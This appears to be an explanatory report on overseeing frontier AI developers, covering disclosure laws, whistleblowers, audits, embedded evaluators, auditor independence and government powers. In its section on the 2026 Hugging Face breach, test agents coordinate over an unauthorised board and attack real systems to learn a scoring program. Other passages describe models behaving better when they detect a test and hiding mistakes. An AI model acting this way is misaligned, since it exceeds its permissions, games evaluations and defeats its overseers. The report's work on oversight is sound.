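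But a reported figure depends on both the pollution and the reporting. If a factory releases *E* tonnes and reports a fraction *r* of it, the public sees

*R* = *r* × *E*.

Suppose *R* falls by 40% while *r* falls from 1 to 0.75 because the factory switched to a formula that gives lower estimates. Actual releases are then 0.6 / 0.75, or 80%, of what they were, so they fell by 20%, half the reported drop. The factory might instead have replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted one, in which case the reported figure is accurate but the neighbors may be no safer.

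*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' self-reported emissions with readings from EPA air monitors. When factories reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, and wind affects their readings, so a mismatch in one place doesn't prove that a report was false.

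Their second test used Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often break this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, broke it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting these two accurately. But if every factory reported exactly half its releases, the first digits would still follow the law, and only something like an air monitor could reveal the shortfall.

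The accuracy of a disclosure system can change. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) studied lead reports from before and after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001. They found that the reports became more accurate, and they call this improvement a puzzle.

Sometimes disclosed numbers are wrong and nobody notices. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that a Boeing plant in Portland had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds, some of which cause cancer, into the air in one year, 1,954 pounds the next and 5,556 the year after that. No public outcry followed. The figures were far too high because Boeing had counted the material it bought without subtracting what stayed on the aircraft or in its filters. EPA staff had asked about the data, but Boeing told them it was accurate and the agency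 apparently didn't pursue the matter. Oregon's regulators had a much lower figure because they require companies to show their calculations, which the regulators then check.

ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% found errors in their own reports. This rate can't be applied to the whole inventory, because the most alarming figures are more likely to be exaggerated, and companies that had underreported had less reason to admit it. Even so, the experts ProPublica interviewed repeatedly called the inventory the best data available, and reporters used it to find places worth investigating.

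When an AI developer runs its own safety tests, readers can't tell from the published results alone why a score improved. Suppose a company reports harmful answers in 2% of its tests, down from 10% for the previous model. The new model may be safer, the company may have chosen easier questions or trained the model on questions very like those in the test, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. To distinguish between these explanations, readers would need a measurement that the developer doesn't control, which is one argument for independent audits.

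### Employees who disclose

Employees sometimes know what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 therefore bars developers from punishing staff for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

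The main protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The main protection also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, not to journalists or outside safety organisations.

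That omission matters in a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. According to KJZZ, two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI had let METR and another outside group examine internal records. Korbak, the main technical contact with METR, wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

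The three published an open letter on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives and were not the source of a press leak. Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

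OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, agrees with the letter about monitoring, and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to discuss the details because it usually keeps employment matters private. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. He writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers, and points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was.

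An outsider can't settle the dispute from the public statements. A developer needs rules about sensitive information because a careless employee could expose a security weakness or a customer's data, and it would sometimes stay silent to protect privacy. A company with a weak case would also have reason to stay silent. If the dispute reached a court under SB 53, talking to METR would probably not count as a protected report in itself, but warning a manager about monitoring might.

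Whoever is right, the dismissals can affect what other employees disclose. If, hypothetically, 30 people know about a hidden danger and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If a controversial dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 45%. In reality, employees' decisions are linked because they watch the same events and talk to one another, so a dismissal can deter many of them at once.

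### What a record can guarantee

Disclosure laws give the public a dated record of what a company claimed. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies must also keep the unredacted originals for five years, so an investigator can later compare a company's statements with its conduct. The laws give some assurance that a large developer will follow its own framework, because breaking it risks a fine. That assurance is limited, since a vague framework is harder to break and the company can rewrite a strict one.

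Incident-reporting rules offer a much weaker guarantee of detection than nuclear inspection does. SB 53 sets a reporting deadline, but the clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the law sets no minimum probability of discovery. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that hardly looks. When California publishes its first totals, a low number could mean that the models are safe or that their developers missed incidents.

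No published document can guarantee an outcome, since a developer may describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway. Disclosure also does not compensate people who are harmed. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's reporting rules, and New York's act gives private individuals no new right to sue. Someone harmed by an escaped agent would have to rely on other laws, but could use the published framework as evidence of what the company had promised to do.

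## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

Readers of a company's own safety tests can't tell why a score improved, but an outsider with access to the company's records might be able to. What the outsider can learn depends on what the company lets them see, and their report is of little use if they rely on the company too much to risk displeasing it.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

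An evaluation measures how a model or a company performs. For example, an evaluator might give a model 200 tasks from a typical cyberattack and count how many it completes. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. If a company says its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with such attacks, a verifier sends it such requests and counts how many get through.

An audit does both, using information the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor of the filter might also read the records of the meeting where the company chose 99%, and ask engineers whether the filter covers their own accounts. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,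 which do this kind of work and would gain from more demand for it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a filter might work perfectly for customers while an unfiltered copy of the model runs inside the company with access to its code. They call this kind of mistaken generalization an abstraction error. The audits they propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

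### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| | What the auditor examines | Access | What the conclusion supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | The best that outside assessors get today, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate |
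| AAL-2 | The system and risks across the company | More private information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader conclusion that depends less on the company's honesty |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deep enough that the auditor takes little for granted | Higher confidence, but serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Deep enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

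Suppose a company claims that its agents have never sabotaged its own research. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the current model and read the company's summary of its monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor could search the monitoring records and question the staff who keep them. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the records were complete and unedited. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, where the declared material was in order but the secret programme was elsewhere.

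Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say that technical and organisational obstacles still prevent anyone from carrying out audits at the top two levels. An outsider who reports today that a company is safe is therefore still partly trusting the company.

A developer can change its model or filter within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

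### What a clean test result can establish

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with a nerve agent in 1,000 separate trials, and it refuses every time. If the model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

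When an evaluator sees no failures in a set of trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%, because with any higher failure rate a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million clean trials.

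Someone who wants the nerve agent can also keep trying. If the failure rate is 0.3%, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator learns little more from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a few, since the model may treat them all alike. Real use also includes situations the evaluator never tested, such as an agent that runs for a week with web access and a company's passwords.

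Tests of dangerous skills can also show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice network, the evaluator knows that it can, but if it fails, the evaluator may have given it poor instructions or the wrong software, and a more patient person might later get it to succeed.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to research by Apollo and OpenAI mentioned in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a model misbehaved in 1% of ordinary uses but recognised nine in ten tests and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. An evaluator running 1,000 tests would then have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

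Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and evaluators cannot assess those procedures by testing the model alone.

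### The Hugging Face breach and its investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents. The company intended each agent to work in isolation, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

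The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three had spent eight hours a day only reading the agents' messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file.

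They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said there was a lack of good methods for understanding what a large group of agents is doing and why.

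People can check the AI readers' work by sampling it. Suppose AI readers had marked all 70,000 messages as unimportant, and a person then read 300 of them at random and agreed every time. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the messages, or 700, could still be important. Reading 3,000 would lower this to 70 but take ten times as long, and one message might be enough to change the investigators' account of what happened.

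The investigation was also limited to the incident that OpenAI invited the three to study. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The number is an allegation in a lawsuit, but outside investigators with six days and one incident to examine could not have confirmed or refuted it.

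Short visits are more useful for finding weaknesses, because the visitor has to succeed only once. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood staff also spent three weeks at OpenAI in the autumn and found flaws in its monitoring.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

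An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a company with access close to that of its own staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in a September 2026 essay. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised on 12 September that its evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies agreed to independent assessments when they signed the voluntary White House Accord later that month.

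Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

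METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier would see less than METR but, like METR, could publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

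On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations OpenAI had chosen. Apollo is to send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models after pre-training. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, helps monitor training runs and correct faults in them.

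| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, code and records, depending on the assessment, and no access to the staff messaging service |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | From Apollo, information that is technically infeasible to share, or that would endanger security or intellectual property |
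| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff whom Apollo and Transluce may speak to, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence |
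| Money and independence | Evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or take its funding | OpenAI supplies Apollo with computing resources, and its rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |

The Anthropic entry in the row on money draws on Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. For OpenAI, Apollo's terms are the best basis for comparison because they are the most detailed.

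### Who may talk, and what evaluators may print

Suppose 200 people work on a training run, and five of them know that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. An evaluator who interviews 20 randomly chosen people from the 200 has a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing that.

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, one of those five could still approach the evaluators unprompted. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who remembers that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact a few weeks earlier might well keep quiet. OpenAI points out that assessors can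 ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list.

A second rule lets Apollo publish what employees tell it in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is partly reasonable, because an employee's casual remark may be wrong and the company should have a chance to correct it. But a true and damaging remark may never be published if the only other evidence is in records that Apollo can't see.

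Apollo did secure the right to describe these limits. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers of the final reports should at least be able to tell which questions Apollo answered and which it had no means of answering.

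Critics think these terms break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that someone who can't use the messaging service and can talk only to colleagues on a permitted list would hardly be an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start one, but he agrees that it falls short of what Altman pledged.

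Some evaluators have said that their access was limited. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce says that its own access is less than an employee's. In October, METR had asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

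OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both companies also worry about trade secrets, and NDTV reports that they initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Deciding what to publish is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, the exact rewards a developer used in training might explain why a model learned to hide its mistakes, but might also help a rival train a better model.

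Developers have a good reason to delay publication as well. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A few weeks' delay would keep a newly found weakness from attackers, but a permanent redaction would also hide whether the company fixed the problem.

### How the two agreements compare with the evaluators' own demands

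In September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions. Companies should use independent evaluators and bring in several organisations with different expertise. They should also let evaluators publish their findings and speak directly to the board, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce, two organisations that stood to benefit from such terms.

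Anthropic nearly meets the condition on access. The letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture. OpenAI falls much further short, since it limits its assessors to agreed questions and, in at least two cases, to approved staff.

OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations working on different problems, while Anthropic has given full access to only one, METR. If METR overlooks a kind of problem, no other evaluator at Anthropic currently has the access to notice it. Anthropic is in talks with others, including Hugging Face, so this may change.

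The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, privacy or security, but calls for a time limit on redacting. METR's terms with Anthropic are closer to this than Apollo's with OpenAI, because the categories of allowed redactions are narrow and METR can publicly dispute individual ones. OpenAI can remove some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, so readers may have to take those conclusions on trust.

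Independence varies even among OpenAI's four assessors. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Retaliation is harder to rule out. The letter calls for protection from lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But a company can also punish an evaluator by inviting a more lenient one next time. Both companies chose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if unpaid.

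### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India measured how much this kind of dependence can distort an audit. In Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

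The researchers left 240 randomly chosen plants under the old system and moved the other 233 to a new one. Under the new system, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where a plant would want them if it hoped to pass without attracting attention.

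Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a pollution limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one, so the false readings were due more to the incentives than to the auditors' skill or character.

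The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show precisely how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements each contributed. Anthropic's rule against funding its evaluators resembles only the change in payment. Neither company assigns its evaluators at random, and so few organisations are qualified that there would be few to choose from. METR, for example, already works inside both companies.

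Repeat measurements would be easier to copy. A second organisation could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. But these results would be harder to check than Gujarat's particle readings, which anyone with the right instrument could verify and compare with the regulator's legal limit. Two competent evaluators could read the same transcripts of an agent's work and disagree in good faith about whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

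### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen had the kind of access that AI evaluators are now asking for. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an American energy company, for about sixteen years. Many Andersen employees worked full time at Enron's Houston headquarters. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting and other services.

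Enron used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and its auditor, Andersen, approved those accounts. Carl Bass, one of the experts who advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy the following month.

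Andersen's staff shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Having auditors inside Enron evidently didn't help the public much. Andersen's staff were well placed to see what the company was doing, and at least one of the firm's experts judged it correctly, but Andersen had $52 million a year to lose by acting on his objections. An AI evaluator who takes no money from the developer is in a better position, although access itself is valuable to an organisation whose reputation depends on it.

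Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also moved the hiring of auditors from the executives whose figures are under review to a committee of independent directors. Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, including the largest ones every year, and can fine auditors or ban them from the work.

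Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor.

The accounting board's record suggests that such a body would help but would not guarantee sound audits. In about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits to review, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, and weak evidence doesn't mean that a company's accounts were false. Still, the inspectors found these problems more than twenty years after the reform, in a profession with detailed rules and a long history.

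Auditors can also game their inspections. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and got confidential information from them about which of its audits the inspectors planned to review. Its staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI model might similarly behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

A board overseeing AI auditors would at first have no agreed standard to apply, because evaluators have not yet settled what a competent audit of a frontier model includes. It would also need powers that no agreement between a company and an evaluator can provide. Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can demand an audit firm's working papers because Congress authorized them to, while METR and Apollo see only what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show them.

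## Government powers over developers

A government can pass a law that forces a developer to open its records, and can fine the developer or halt a project if the developer refuses. How much this protects the public depends partly on when the government steps in.

### Licences, inspections, penalties and promises

Under a licensing system, a developer needs official approval before it releases a model. That is a process guarantee, since nobody can legally sell an unapproved model. It would guarantee outcomes only if officials could reliably tell dangerous models from safe ones, and a model that passes a thousand tests could still fail 0.3% of the time. A release licence would also not have stopped the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved and officials would have had to license the test itself.

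Inspection can provide a guarantee of detection. Inspectors with a legal right of entry can read a company's monitoring records and question its staff at any stage, including while the company uses a model only internally. The strength of the guarantee depends on how often inspectors visit and whether they can look beyond what the company declares, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

Penalties after harm guarantee a remedy, and the prospect of them can also prevent harm. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required two-month test. The fine is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion, but the company thinks the regulator has only a one in ten chance of noticing. The expected fine is then $150 million, less than the company would gain by breaking the rule. Skipping the test stops being profitable once the chance of detection rises above one in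 five, so penalties need some form of inspection to deter violations.

A voluntary agreement gives a process guarantee that lasts as long as the company chooses to honour it. Its main advantage is speed. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, and few legislatures could act that quickly.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways for an overseer to find violations. In a "police patrol", the overseer examines a sample of activity on its own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice violations and complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress seemed to neglect its supervision of federal agencies because it preferred fire alarms.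 They considered this preference sensible, since patrols spend time where nothing is wrong and miss violations outside the sample.

Relying on outsiders to raise an alarm suits harms that they can see and survive. People can complain when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harms of this sort. Hugging Face could also raise an alarm about its intruder. But nobody outside a company would notice an agent secretly sabotaging the company's safety research, and outsiders would first learn of an engineered epidemic when people fell sick.

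Patrols can find such cases, but not very efficiently. If inspectors examine a random 5% of a developer's internal projects every quarter and recognise any problem they see, they have a 19% chance of catching a project that goes wrong for a whole year. One employee who names the project can raise that to near certainty. Whistleblowers therefore help an inspectorate a lot, and they benefit from its power to follow up on their reports.

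### The powers that exist now

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

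The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under these powers yet. Four months is a short time for a careful investigation, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of how willing it is to use them. The rules also apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market, so they do not cover most of what a Californian laboratory does before release.

The American federal government relies on developers' cooperation. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier plan proposed 90 days. A classified set of tests measures a model's hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers. The law firm Lewis Brisbois explains in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary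 Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing, but that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice because refusing could draw national security scrutiny.

Officials presented the detailed framework to companies in August but do not plan to publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. A company must limit its employees' access to the model during the review and keep detailed logs, which would at least restrict internal use for a few weeks. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a review would miss problems that arose earlier in training. If a reviewed model later causes harm, the public will be unable to tell whether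 officials missed the danger or saw it and had no power to act.

In September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by early June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill adds outside audits to the kind of disclosure that California and New York require. In its original form, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits. That would have replaced part of a remedy guarantee with a process guarantee, leaving an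 injured person worse off if the certifier was careless. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he relies on public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the public, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both laws apply to any business. The Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

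In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. His office also alleges that agents reached government databases holding sensitive health information, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

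OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A regulator that waits for an alarm and then sues one company at a time will treat similar conduct unevenly. Uneven treatment doesn't make OpenAI's conduct any safer, though, and the state could still bring cases against Anthropic and Meta.

The state has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. It opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The state's complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarises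 this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the two sides cannot agree, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the records, which Apollo and METR cannot do.

The case also shows how a voluntary promise can gain some legal force. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. A company that signed the White House Accord and then ignored it might face a similar claim under state law.

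### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the federal rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
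|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
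| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. A company that followed a weak framework would pass the audit but could fail the verification.

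To pass, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. The verifier would have to tell these two probabilities apart, but no existing test can do that reliably for an event that has never happened. The comparison also weighs benefits that go largely to the company and its customers against risks that fall on everyone.

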